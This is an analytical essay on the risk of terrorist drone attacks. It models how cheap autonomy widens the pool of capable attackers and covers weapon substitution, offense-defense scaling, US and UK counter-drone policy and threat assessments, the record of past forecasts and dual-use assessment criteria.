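As an invented example, suppose that among people willing to attack with a drone, 50 percent can get a suitable aircraft, 40 percent can fly it well enough and 5 percent have lethal means, such as a working explosive. Cheap autonomy then raises the share with an aircraft to 95 percent and the share with the skill to 80 percent, but doesn't change the share with lethal means.

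The requirements might be independent, which would mean that people with explosives are no more likely than the others to own a drone or fly it well. The share who meet all three requirements is then the product of the separate shares:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.010, \qquad 0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.038.$$

That is nearly a fourfold increase, from 10 capable people in every 1,000 to 38.

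But perhaps the same people clear every hurdle. If everyone with lethal means can also fly, and everyone who can fly has an aircraft, the share who meet all three requirements is simply the share who meet the hardest one. That share is 5 percent before and after, or 50 people in every 1,000, so cheap autonomy adds nobody. (This is hardly a reassuring case, since it starts with more capable people than the independent case ends with.)

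The table adds two variations, also with invented numbers.

| Change | If the requirements are independent | If the same people clear every hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap autonomy, when 5 percent have lethal means | 1% → 3.8% | 5% → 5% |
| Cheap autonomy, when everyone has lethal means | 20% → 76% | 40% → 80% |
| No new autonomy, but lethal means go from 5 to 10 percent | 1% → 2% | 5% → 10% |

Armed groups at war usually have munitions, so the middle row fits them best. Cheap autonomy at least doubles their capable share under either assumption. Much of the dispute about correlation therefore concerns lone actors and small cells, for whom lethal materials seem scarce. Doubling the supply of those materials would double the number of capable people in this group under either assumption, so keeping them scarce is worthwhile even if nobody can settle the dispute.

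Where lethal means are rare, the effect of autonomy depends on the share of people with lethal means who could already fly a suitable drone. If that share is $q$, autonomy can multiply the number of capable people by at most $1/q$. In the independent case $q$ is 0.2, so the limit is fivefold. If half of the people with explosives can already fly a suitable drone, the number can at most double. If people with explosives are unusually bad pilots, the increase could be larger than in the independent case.

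Court records could give a rough estimate of $q$, but drone plots are the wrong sample. Ferdaus and Philippi had aircraft and turned to undercover agents for high explosives, and we would expect many such people under either assumption. The informative cases are those in which people had a working bomb. The Queensland suspects allegedly had a drone as well, and so did Joshua Brydon in Maine, but these cases drew attention partly because of the drones. A fair estimate would require going through all bomb plots and counting the plotters who could have flown a drone. Even then, the count would understate how many were able to, because someone without a drone may never have wanted one.

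Comparing plots from before and after 2013 is no easier. If the independence assumption holds, the cheaper and simpler drones sold since then should have multiplied the number of capable lone actors, but there are too few known plots to tell a fourfold rise from no rise.

*Who Should We Fear More*, a model of biological attacks, gives a theoretical reason to expect abilities to cluster. It treats an attack as a chain of steps in which luck at one step doesn't affect luck at the next, but each actor has a level of power that affects its chances at every step. A few actors are very powerful and most are weak. Powerful actors therefore tend to complete all the steps, and the most likely perpetrator in the model is a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

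In an example with invented numbers, 990 weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 percent chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.001 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 8.1 |

A drone attack has six requirements. If autonomy removed two of them, weak actors would be about a hundred times more likely to succeed, but strong actors would still carry out nearly all successful attacks. Weak actors would overtake them only if most of the requirements were removed. With real drones, the remaining requirements are probably harder to meet than the ones autonomy removes, which would keep weak actors behind for longer.

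### Switching between weapons

A person who becomes able to attack with a drone may already have been able to attack with a car. Economists of terrorism treat attackers as choosing among methods based on what each requires and what it could achieve. When one method becomes harder, some attackers switch to another, which is called the substitution effect. By the same reasoning, a method that becomes easier should draw some users away from other weapons and attract some people who previously had no workable plan.

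Most of the evidence comes from cases where an attack method became harder to use. Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in early 1973, and the economist William Landes later estimated that without them there would have been at least 2.7 more American hijackings every three months. Landes studied only hijackings, so his estimate doesn't show what would-be hijackers did instead. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines several types of transnational attack, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. Its method predicts attacks of each type from past attacks of every type, then tests for an abrupt change when a policy begins.

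Research has found that some types of attack are substitutes, while others are complements, which rise and fall together. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) reviews the estimates for metal detectors. After their introduction, hijackings fell by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-takings rose by about four at first and just over five in the longer run. Other kinds of hostage-taking therefore replaced between a third and a half of the hijackings that the detectors prevented. An updated study found that incidents with casualties rose by nearly nine a quarter at first and later by more than 12, because hijackings had usually killed few people and the methods that replaced them killed more.

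The detectors may not have caused all of the fall in hijackings, because the United States and Cuba also signed an anti-hijacking agreement in February 1973. Sandler co-wrote both the original study and the review, which makes the review a less independent check. But evidence from other policies also supports the general finding that attackers adapt. After the United States fortified its embassies, for example, assassinations of diplomats outside them increased.

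Easier access to drones could raise or lower the number of deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 lone actors a year attack with guns, vehicles or knives and kill two people each. Drones then become easier to use, ten of the 20 switch to them, and three people who would otherwise have done nothing also attack with drones. If each drone attack kills 0.5 people, a little more than the average in Mexico or Colombia, attacks rise from 20 to 23 but deaths fall from 40 to 26.5. Deaths would return to 40 only with 30 newcomers instead of three. If there are three newcomers but each drone attack kills four people, deaths rise to 72.

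The lower figure is probably too optimistic for people who choose to switch. Someone with a gun has little reason to switch to a weapon that kills fewer people, unless the drone offers something else, such as publicity or a better chance of escape. Those who do switch can probably do more with a drone than the average user. Stewart observes that terrorists increasingly prefer guns, vehicles and knives, which suggests that few have switched so far.

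A drone also adds an attack, instead of replacing one by other means, when the attacker has no other way to reach a particular place or official. This probably matters most for attackers with a fixed grievance against someone well protected, such as the military defectors who tried to kill Nicolás Maduro. An attacker who just wants to kill many people has plenty of other options.

Drones can also make other weapons more useful. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) defines two activities as complements if doing more of one raises the return from the other, and as substitutes if doing more of one reduces that return. In the Christchurch attack, a drone used for scouting was at most a complement to the guns that killed people. In the alleged White House plot, the drones were meant to drive people towards gunmen. Cheaper drones could therefore contribute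 to more shootings even if the number of drone attacks did not rise.

Armed groups may be especially likely to add drones to what they already do, because an insurgency can mount hundreds of attacks of different kinds, while a lone actor usually gets only one and has to choose a method. Gleditsch and colleagues compared terrorist attacks with conventional fighting in civil wars, using data that identify which group carried out each event. They found little sign that terrorism was replacing conventional war, and more evidence that groups were increasingly combining the two. Their examples include the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, whose suicide bombings in the capital drew government forces away from the northern front. The study is about tactics rather than weapons, and the line between terrorism and civil war is often blurred in the data. Still, its findings fit the figures from Colombia, where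 drones probably did not just replace other methods.

### When both sides spend more

Defenders can also buy cheap drones, sensors and software. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most researchers have assumed, without testing it, that new technologies favour the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a theory in which whether attackers or defenders benefit changes with how much both sides spend.

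They write the expected success of an attack as $F(A, D)$, where $A$ is the attacker's investment and $D$ the defender's. When they increase both investments and keep the ratio constant, the expected success often changes. For example, a wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because an army can go round it. If both sides double their spending and the defender can now finish the wall, the defender gains more.

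One of their models, about flaws in software, has simple arithmetic. Suppose a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each search at random and find the same share $p$ of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

$$10\,p\,(1-p).$$

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender search for them independently, the attacker finds on average 0.9 flaws that the defender misses when each side finds a tenth of them, 2.5 when each finds half, and 0.9 again when each finds nine-tenths. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

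They identify four conditions that together produce it. First, a full defence at any one point must stop an attack there. Second, enough spending must make a full defence possible at every point. Third, at lower levels of spending, the attacker must be likely to find a point where it is well ahead of the defender. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and must achieve something if it succeeds at any point.

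Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. In a standard model, $A$ missiles attack a ship that fires $D$ interceptors, spread evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance $P$ of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a chance $Q$ of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

$$Q \times A \times (1-P)^{D/A}.$$

With as many interceptors as missiles, and invented values of $P = 0.8$ and $Q = 0.5$, ten missiles produce one hit and 100 produce ten. The defender never catches up, because interceptors would get in one another's way before they could form a solid barrier.

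Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn, so a defender might be able to fill the airspace. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing swarms to help attackers at first, and consider it "plausible but far from certain" that even larger swarms would eventually help defenders. They were writing about swarms that did not yet exist, and they assume that defending drones are the main protection.

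"First" and "eventually" here refer to levels of spending, not dates. Defenders who stop buying before they can fully cover a target never gain the advantage. The theory also suits armies and large armed groups better than lone actors, who can't increase the size of an attack very far without more money, more helpers and a greater risk of being noticed. In Myanmar, where an army could spend heavily on jamming, the resistance's drone attacks did decline, although disrupted supplies contributed.

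### The cost of protecting many places

Garfinkel and Dafoe's drone example has a single target, such as a group of warships, but a government at home has to consider many, such as stadiums, power stations and parades. Paterson and Khalil point out that equipment against small drones is cheap by the standards of air defence, but that each system covers only a small area and needs constant monitoring. Staffing alone is expensive, because keeping one post filled around the clock (168 hours a week) takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

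The total cost of protection grows with the number of sites, while an attacker needs to choose only one. In a hypothetical case where protecting one site costs $1 million a year, protecting 1,000 sites would cost $1 billion a year, even if none were attacked. Cheaper defensive equipment would help, but it would not reduce staffing costs much. Governments therefore have to concentrate protection on a few permanent sites and on large events that last for days or weeks.

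This spending is harder to judge because attackers can substitute one target for another. If guards at one stadium lead an attacker to choose another, the first stadium is safer but the country may not be. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, this gives each country a reason to spend too much on defences, which push attacks elsewhere, and too little on acting against the terrorist group itself, which would benefit everyone. Cities and venues within one country face similar incentives, but a national government can consider the effect on all of them.

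How much terrorism shifts from place to place is uncertain. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, tighter borders after the September 11 attacks shifted terrorism from North America and Europe towards the Middle East, Africa and Asia. But Enders and Sandler (2005) found no evidence of a shift towards poorer countries in data up to 2003. The two findings are compatible, because a region can contain both rich and poor countries, and two years was a short time to see a change. Neither is much evidence about lone actors, who are more likely to choose another place nearby than another continent.

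Investigation avoids some of these costs. Detectives who find a plotter protect every site that person might have chosen, and their workload depends on the number of suspects rather than the number of sites. Investigators stopped most known drone plots outside war zones by finding the plotters. Equipment at the site is a second layer of defense, most useful against people the police did not know about.

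### Counter-drone powers in the United States

Laws as well as costs limit defence against drones, because stopping a drone in flight can be a crime. In the United States, intercepting a drone's signals may break surveillance law, and disabling it may break laws against destroying aircraft. Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments in 2018. Local police still had to rely on federal officers to stop a drone in flight, according to the White House's *Protecting America's Airspace* (2025).

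The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison authorities. The government also awarded $250 million in counter-drone grants. The two departments issued rules on 1 July 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) summarises. A free online course qualifies officers to detect drones and warn their operators. To disable or seize a drone in flight, they need a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama, or a shorter one if they work only at prisons.

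Officers may act against a drone only if they judge the threat credible, and their response must be proportionate. They must use approved technology, notify the aviation authorities within five minutes of switching on a system that can stop a drone, and report within 48 hours of using it. They may not use these powers solely to monitor or disrupt people exercising their rights to free speech and assembly. These rules make each deployment slower and more expensive, but they protect other aircraft and lawful drone users, who vastly outnumber attackers.

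Counter-drone training has been slow to expand. By 1 July 2026 the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, giving priority to cities hosting World Cup matches. In October, 29 governors asked the federal government for more places (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). In November, five federal departments agreed to coordinate their counter-drone work and to evaluate technologies before using them (Singsit, 2026, *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*). Shared evaluation should save money because agencies would not each have to test the same equipment.

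By 20 June, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone flights into restricted airspace at American World Cup venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). If nearly all the flights took place after the tournament began on 11 June, they averaged about 60 a day across 11 host cities. The figure counts intrusions, not attacks, and many of the operators may have been fans who wanted a picture. Police still have to decide quickly whether each drone is dangerous, so cheap drones create work for defenders even when nobody means any harm.

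Defensive measures can also harm bystanders. In July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, gave qualifying police forces permission to use approved systems that transmit radio signals for 180 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes a challenge from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. CTIA fears that jamming will disrupt lawful communications and wants the FCC to begin with a closely monitored pilot programme. It also argues that Congress never exempted local police from the ban on deliberate radio interference. The FCC's wireless bureau considers police immune from the ban when they act within the federally supervised scheme. CTIA's members have a commercial interest in undisturbed networks, but interference near a stadium could also stop people there from making emergency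 calls.

It is too early to tell whether the new powers will prevent attacks, and their effect would be hard to measure because such attacks were already very rare. Congress will still have to judge the powers, since the police's authority expires at the end of 2031 (FCC, 2026).

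## How do threat assessments estimate the danger?

Fatal drone attacks in peaceful countries are too rare for governments to estimate the danger by counting past attacks, so officials and researchers rely on judgement. Some score each risk on a fixed scale, while others describe threats in words, track what attackers could do, ask experts to rank dangers, or multiply the probabilities of each step in a chain of events.

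### Britain's scored register

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do, and panels of experts challenge the results.

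Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5. The table's bands for deaths come from the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services, so an event that kills nobody can still score highly.

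For malicious risks, officials combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their likely targets into one percentage. This percentage covers two years, compared with five for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats change faster. The different periods undermine the like-for-like comparison that the government says the common scale allows. If the chance is the same every year, 25 percent over two years is about 13 percent a year ($1-0.75^{1/2}$), while 25 percent over five years is about 6 percent a year ($1-0.75^{1/5}$). A terrorist threat may therefore be more than twice as likely in any year as a flood with the same score.

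The bands are also wide. A risk that scores 3 for both likelihood and deaths could be a 1 percent chance of 41 deaths or a 5 percent chance of 200, so the expected number of deaths could range from 0.4 to 10. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The register is more useful for deciding what to prepare for than for measuring the danger.

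Malicious drones entered the register in 2023, according to the IET's *Severed internet cables and malicious drones enter national list of risks*. The 2025 edition describes only one scenario, the deliberate use of a drone at an airport, which could disrupt flights and raise safety concerns. The entry adds that the government also plans for criminal and terrorist use, but doesn't describe what such use might involve. It appears in the chapter's section on accidents and systems failures, although the scenario assumes malicious intent.

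The 2025 edition has no public score for the drone scenario. An earlier version of the entry, the Cabinet Office's *Malicious drone incident*, had a chart of likelihood and impact, but the government removed it in 2025 without explaining why. The numbered list of scored risks in that edition skips from 21, an aviation collision, to 23, the disruption of space-based services. The guide to the 2026 edition doesn't mention drones. Its page on terrorism gives vehicles, knives, explosives and fire as examples of attack methods.

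The government may still consider drones dangerous. The register classifies most attacks by what they hit, so a drone attack on a crowd could fall under terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places, which scored 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood in 2025. The register is therefore a poor tool for judging how much risk drones add, because they could make such attacks easier without changing the score.

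The UK government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) is better suited to covering a gradual fall in the barrier to entry. It covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, including change in the nature of terrorism. The government considers ordinary probability estimates less useful for slow trends like this, so it also gives no score for whether cheap technology widens the pool of attackers.

Britain also publishes a single threat level for all terrorism. On 30 April 2026 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre raised it from "substantial" to "severe", meaning that an attack is highly likely, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026). The change followed a stabbing in north London, but the announcement also cited a growing threat from individuals and small groups based in Britain, whom cheap technology might help. The threat level does not indicate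 which weapons they are likely to use.

### American assessments without scores

The main American equivalent, the Department of Homeland Security's Homeland Threat Assessment, describes threats without scoring them. In the last known edition, published on 2 October 2024, the department judged that the threat of foreign and domestic terrorism remained high, according to Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High*.

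A threat rating in words, such as "high", avoids the false precision of a number but is hard to check afterwards. One reader may take "high" to mean a 20 percent chance of a serious attack in the next year and another may take it to mean 80 percent, so the assessment can seem right whether or not an attack happens.

By early 2026, the Department of Homeland Security had not published a threat report since Donald Trump returned to office, according to Newswav's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office*. *Leaked Doc*, by the journalist Ken Klippenstein, describes an unpublished 2026 version. According to that version, domestic violent extremists have been the most active terrorist attackers and plotters in recent years and are expected to remain so.

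Other American documents deal with drones more directly. The ODNI's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, warns officials about Mexican cartels' drones. In Congress, the *Detecting and Evaluating Foreign Exploitation of Novel Drones Act* would require a yearly assessment of the terrorist threat from drones. The bill concerns foreign adversaries, including terrorist organisations, so it seems to leave out domestic extremists without foreign ties. The leaked assessment, however, ranks domestic extremists as the most active.

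### Tracking capability

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage also devised a framework for judging new technology. An analyst first examines changes to a drone's components and to the system as a whole, including whether they make it cheaper or easier to use. The analyst then considers whether those changes give violent groups more scale (more drones at once), speed or range, and finally judges how much the result could increase an attack's impact or surprise defenders.

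Developments in the war in Ukraine are worrying on all three of the framework's measures. Armies now routinely launch drones in large numbers, FPV drones have shown the value of speed, and long-range drones have become more common. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage conclude that all three capabilities are becoming more accessible to terrorist groups, and that AI-assisted targeting could make future attacks more precise and damaging.

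This method is a sensible way to spot new capabilities early, and it doesn't need a long record of attacks. But it covers only some of what an attacker needs. It leaves out intent, the supply of explosives and the chance that police will find the plotters first, which seem to have mattered most outside war zones. It also has no common unit, so an analyst can't say whether doubling the range matters more than halving the price.

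From 2018 to 2024, drones kept getting cheaper but terrorist methods plateaued. An analyst using this framework at the time would probably have expected those methods to advance much more than they did. Analysts can use the framework to identify what has become possible, but they also need to assess who will do it and what might stop them.

*The Logic of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, reviews research on who uses drones and why they choose them over other tactics, including both barriers and enabling factors. An assessment that also drew on this kind of research would come closer to covering everything an attack requires.

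### Asking experts to rank threats

In 2019 researchers at University College London invited 31 people from universities, government, the police and industry to a two-day workshop on crimes that artificial intelligence might make possible over the next 15 years. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell et al., 2020) reports the results. The researchers had collected 20 threats from academic papers, news and fiction. The participants sorted them by how much each would harm victims, how fully it would achieve the criminal's aim, how feasible it was and how hard it would be to stop.

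Participants had to spread the threats across a fixed distribution, so they could not place everything near the top. They ranked fake audio and video of real people as the greatest concern. They also ranked the use of driverless vehicles as weapons high, and placed autonomous attack drones and military robots in the middle group. Participants thought attack drones could do great harm but would be easier to defend against than many of the other threats, because physical barriers protect against them in many settings.

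A forced ranking reveals priorities well, but it doesn't measure the absolute size of a danger. If all 20 threats became twice as likely, the ranking would stay the same. The result also depends on who takes part and what they have seen recently. The workshop took place three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the same people might well have ranked attack drones higher in 2023. Convincing fakes of real people have since become a common tool of fraud, which supports the top ranking, but the 15-year period is far from over.

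### Event trees and their critics

An event tree divides an attack into steps and gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that outcome. Multiplying that chance by the harm the outcome would cause, then adding the results for all branches, gives an estimate of the total risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over two years there is a 40 percent chance that somebody seriously tries to attack with a drone. That person has a 10 percent chance of getting lethal means, then a 30 percent chance of avoiding detection, then a 30 percent chance of killing anyone. The chance of a fatal attack is

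$$0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.0036,$$

or 0.36 percent, which would score 2 for likelihood on the British scale. If all four guesses are half what they should be, the true figure is 5.8 percent, a score of 4. If they are all double what they should be, it is 0.02 percent, a score of 1. Errors often partly cancel out, but a shared cause, such as a general tendency to overrate terrorists, would push them all in the same direction.

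The best-known use of event trees in assessing terrorism risk concerns biological weapons. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security used a tree with 17 steps to compare the risks from 28 biological agents. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised the government not to base decisions on it until the department had fixed the method's faults.

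The committee thought the model was more complicated than the evidence could support. It also objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities, like valve failures. Terrorists watch what defenders do and choose the option that best serves their aims, so the committee wanted models that represent those choices explicitly.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell et al., 2010) defends a role for probabilities in assessing terrorism risk. It argues that a probability of attack can express an analyst's uncertainty about what an intelligent opponent will do, without implying that the opponent acts at random. Analysts can also use a model of the attacker's choices to estimate the probabilities in an event tree, though they still have to guess what the attacker wants and knows. The paper concludes that no single method is enough.

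Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the problem remains even if the analysts are unbiased and well calibrated, because attackers may know things that the analysts do not. For example, if only one of ten plans would work and an analyst cannot tell which, the analyst is correct to give each a 10 percent chance of success. But if the plotters test their plans and abandon the nine that fail, every attack they carry out will succeed. Multiplying the number of attacks by 10 percent would then give only a tenth of the true number of successful attacks.

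This objection is serious, but how serious depends on the attacker. An armed group can try a method repeatedly, see how an army responds and change it. A lone actor has less opportunity to test anything without being noticed, and has usually learned much less about the defences. Probabilities are therefore more defensible for a lone actor's practical hurdles, such as getting explosives, than for an insurgency's choice of its next target. Even for those hurdles, analysts would do better to give a range than a single figure.

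Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that work tolerably well across many possible attacks over those that look best under one set of probabilities. Police investigation fits this advice because it can stop a plotter whatever the weapon or target. The British register's method is open to the same criticism as the event trees because it also reduces intent, capability and vulnerability to one percentage. But the government partly hedges against error by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties.

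### How past forecasts have fared

In *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (October 2016), Rassler reviewed the cases in which terrorists had used drones or shown serious interest in them. He rated an attack with one remote-controlled drone as moderately probable, with low to moderate lethality. He also thought Hezbollah's reported bombing of Syrian rebels that August might be the first in a wave of similar incidents.

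The wave Rassler forecast came quickly, and by the following spring Islamic State was carrying out 60 to 100 armed drone attacks a month. The lethality rating has also been accurate, since most recorded attacks have killed nobody. But his forecast was hard to prove wrong, because he allowed "months, years and decades" for the wave to arrive.

Some of the patterns he found did not last. He noted that three of the four groups with drone programmes in 2016 had existed for more than a decade. Many of Myanmar's resistance groups, however, took up drones soon after the 2021 coup. He found no individual drone plots inspired by Islamic State outside its territory in Syria and Iraq, but police have since uncovered several cases linked to the group. He thought terrorists had done so little harm because of the technical limits of commercial drones, the terrorists' own choices and governments' countermeasures.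 Commercial drones have improved a great deal since then, but peaceful countries have not seen a series of deadly drone attacks, so technical limits were probably not the main obstacle there.

Official warnings about the United States have done less well. In September 2017 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a Senate committee that he expected terrorist drone attacks to reach the country imminently. That November a Homeland Security bulletin warned that groups overseas were gaining battlefield experience with drones that they could use outside conflict zones, as WSVN's *Homeland Security bulletin warns about armed drones threat to aviation* reported. Eight years later, Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Factors in Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, still found no recorded terrorist drone attack in the country. (The alleged attacks in Maine arose from a local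 dispute, so they would not count as terrorism on most definitions.)

Scott Stewart's July 2018 Stratfor column was more cautious about attacks in the West. It appeared less than three weeks before the failed attack on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

| Forecast | What it expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gilli and Gilli, 2016 | Drones would not promote regional instability | Doubtful: drones have aided insurgents in several wars but caused few of the deaths |
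| Rassler, October 2016 | Possibly a wave of armed drone attacks, with low to moderate lethality | Correct, and the wave came within months |
| Wray, September 2017 | Attacks in the United States imminently | None recorded by 2025 |
| Homeland Security, November 2017 | Groups could take battlefield methods outside conflict zones | Several plots, but no recorded attack in the United States by 2025 |
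| Stewart, July 2018 | More attacks worldwide, and more panic than damage in the West | Attacks rose; the rest is largely untested |

In this small selection, forecasts that armed groups at war would adopt drones came true, sometimes sooner than expected, but most forecasts of attacks in peaceful countries have not come true so far. That is what one would expect if cheap drones mainly help organisations that already have explosives and fighters.

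The eight years without a terrorist drone attack in the United States are evidence against a high annual risk but not against a modest one. If the annual risk had been 20 percent, the chance of eight such years would have been 17 percent ($0.8^8$). At 5 percent, it would have been 66 percent. Wray's "imminently" suggests an annual risk above 20 percent, which now looks wrong.

Warnings can also prevent the events they predict, so a forecast that doesn't come true may still have been sound. Wray's warning may have made agents more alert. But investigators stopped the known American plots mainly through informants and undercover work, which the FBI was already using against terrorists before drones became a major concern.

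Recent forecasts will be no easier to judge than earlier ones unless they include dates. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, for example, set no deadline for the new burst they expect. A testable version might give the probability that a terrorist drone will kill someone in the European Union or the United States before the end of 2028. Researchers could compare many such forecasts with what happened and learn whose judgement deserves more weight.

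### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to stay quiet

Companies that sell protection against drones have a financial interest in how serious the threat appears. In *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure*, Swisher (2026), chief revenue officer of the drone-tracking company SkySafe, warned utilities that drones are effective tools for people who mean them harm. Tarre (2026), in *DroneShield warns airports lack counter-drone plans*, reported a survey by another counter-drone company in which 17 percent of respondents, four of only 23 operators, had no formal plan for drones. These companies may be right, and they often know the technology well, but they have little reason to publish a survey showing that customers are prepared.

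Officials have a different reason to warn. The public will blame them for an attack they did not foresee, but few people remember a warning about an attack that never happened. The September 11 commission criticised a "failure of imagination", as Semafor recalled in an article about new threats. That criticism encourages analysts to imagine more kinds of attack, which is useful, but a vividly imagined attack can come to seem more probable than it is.

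Evidence from wars can have the same effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared* calls drones the most pressing threat from terrorists and hostile actors today, and arguably of the past quarter century. Its examples are the wars in Ukraine and Iran, fighting in the Middle East and the Hamas attacks of October 2023. These are good evidence about armies and large armed groups but weak evidence about terrorists in peaceful countries, who have killed hundreds of people over the same 25 years with bombs, guns and vehicles. The US government's November 2026 plan to coordinate its counter-drone work also came against the background of the war with Iran. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) noted that the plan did not identify a single new or imminent threat.

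Raw counts of reports can also make the danger look larger. British police received more than 6,000 reports of drone incidents in 2023, but only about 11 percent involved a criminal offence, according to ProtectUK, a police counter-terrorism website. Many of those roughly 660 offences were probably careless flights near airports.

Governments may also say too little about a threat because they don't want to frighten people, reveal what they know or admit that they are unprepared. Harding (2026), in *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, reported criticism that the British government was "squeamish" about telling the public about threats. This reluctance may explain the missing drone score, or officials may have had a good security reason to remove it.

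Politics can also affect what the public hears. In early 2026 the White House angrily denied a report that the FBI had warned Californian police about a possible Iranian drone attack. Newswav quoted an FBI alert that Iran had "allegedly aspired" to carry one out. An alleged aspiration is evidence of intent at most, so such an alert could be accurate even if the chance of an attack was tiny. The Department of Homeland Security says it still gives local officials critical intelligence about terrorism. If so, its public silence reveals little about what the government privately believes, and outside researchers have less official material to check their own estimates against.

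## How do dual-use assessments judge a civilian technology?

A dual-use assessment is a judgement of how someone could misuse a technology or piece of research, weighed against its benefits. It starts from the technology, whereas a threat assessment starts from the people who might attack. A robotics engineer deciding whether to publish navigation software usually knows nothing about those people. Most methods for dual-use assessment come from biology and chemistry, and robotics researchers have only recently begun to borrow them.

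### Tucker's criteria

*Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker, 2010) is one of the most systematic dual-use assessments. The study, led by Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, compared 14 new technologies by their risk of misuse and their "governability", meaning how easily governments or professions could control them. A revised version came out in 2012.

| Criterion | What an assessor considers |
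|---|---|
| **Risk of misuse** | |
| Ease of misuse | How much expertise it takes, including skills that people learn only by practice |
| Accessibility | Whether outsiders can get the technology, and at what cost |
| Magnitude of harm | Deaths, injuries, economic damage and social disruption |
| Imminence | How soon someone could misuse it |
| **Governability** | |
| Embodiment | Hardware is easier to control than information |
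| Maturity | Control is easiest between the prototype and the first sales |
| Convergence | Fewer scientific disciplines make control easier |
| Rate of advance | Slower progress makes control easier |
| International diffusion | Fewer countries make control easier |

Assessors rate each criterion high, medium or low, then average the ratings. A technology can score medium or high for misuse only if it allows more harm than existing technologies do, which is close to marginal risk. Tucker thought binding laws could work for highly governable technologies, but that only education and codes of conduct were realistic for those with low governability.

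Free navigation software would probably score low for governability on all five of Tucker's criteria, though Tucker did not assess drones. The software is information, is already widely available, draws on several disciplines, improves quickly and crosses borders easily. Swarm software is a better candidate for control because it is still between prototype and early sale, and its documented users are armed forces. The opportunity to control it will have mostly passed if lone actors can ever buy it in a shop.

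Averaging is a poor way to combine the misuse criteria. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, a technology that scores high on three criteria but low on accessibility averages 2.5, even if almost nobody can get it. Low accessibility should reduce the result much more, because it limits misuse however high the other scores are.

In practice, Tucker's overall risk ratings don't always look like averages. His study includes transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to alter brain activity. The equipment was reasonably priced and already in medical use, which suggests fairly high ratings for accessibility and imminence. Tucker still rated its overall risk low because it can harm only one person at a time. That conclusion is sensible, but it seems to have been decided by the magnitude of harm alone.

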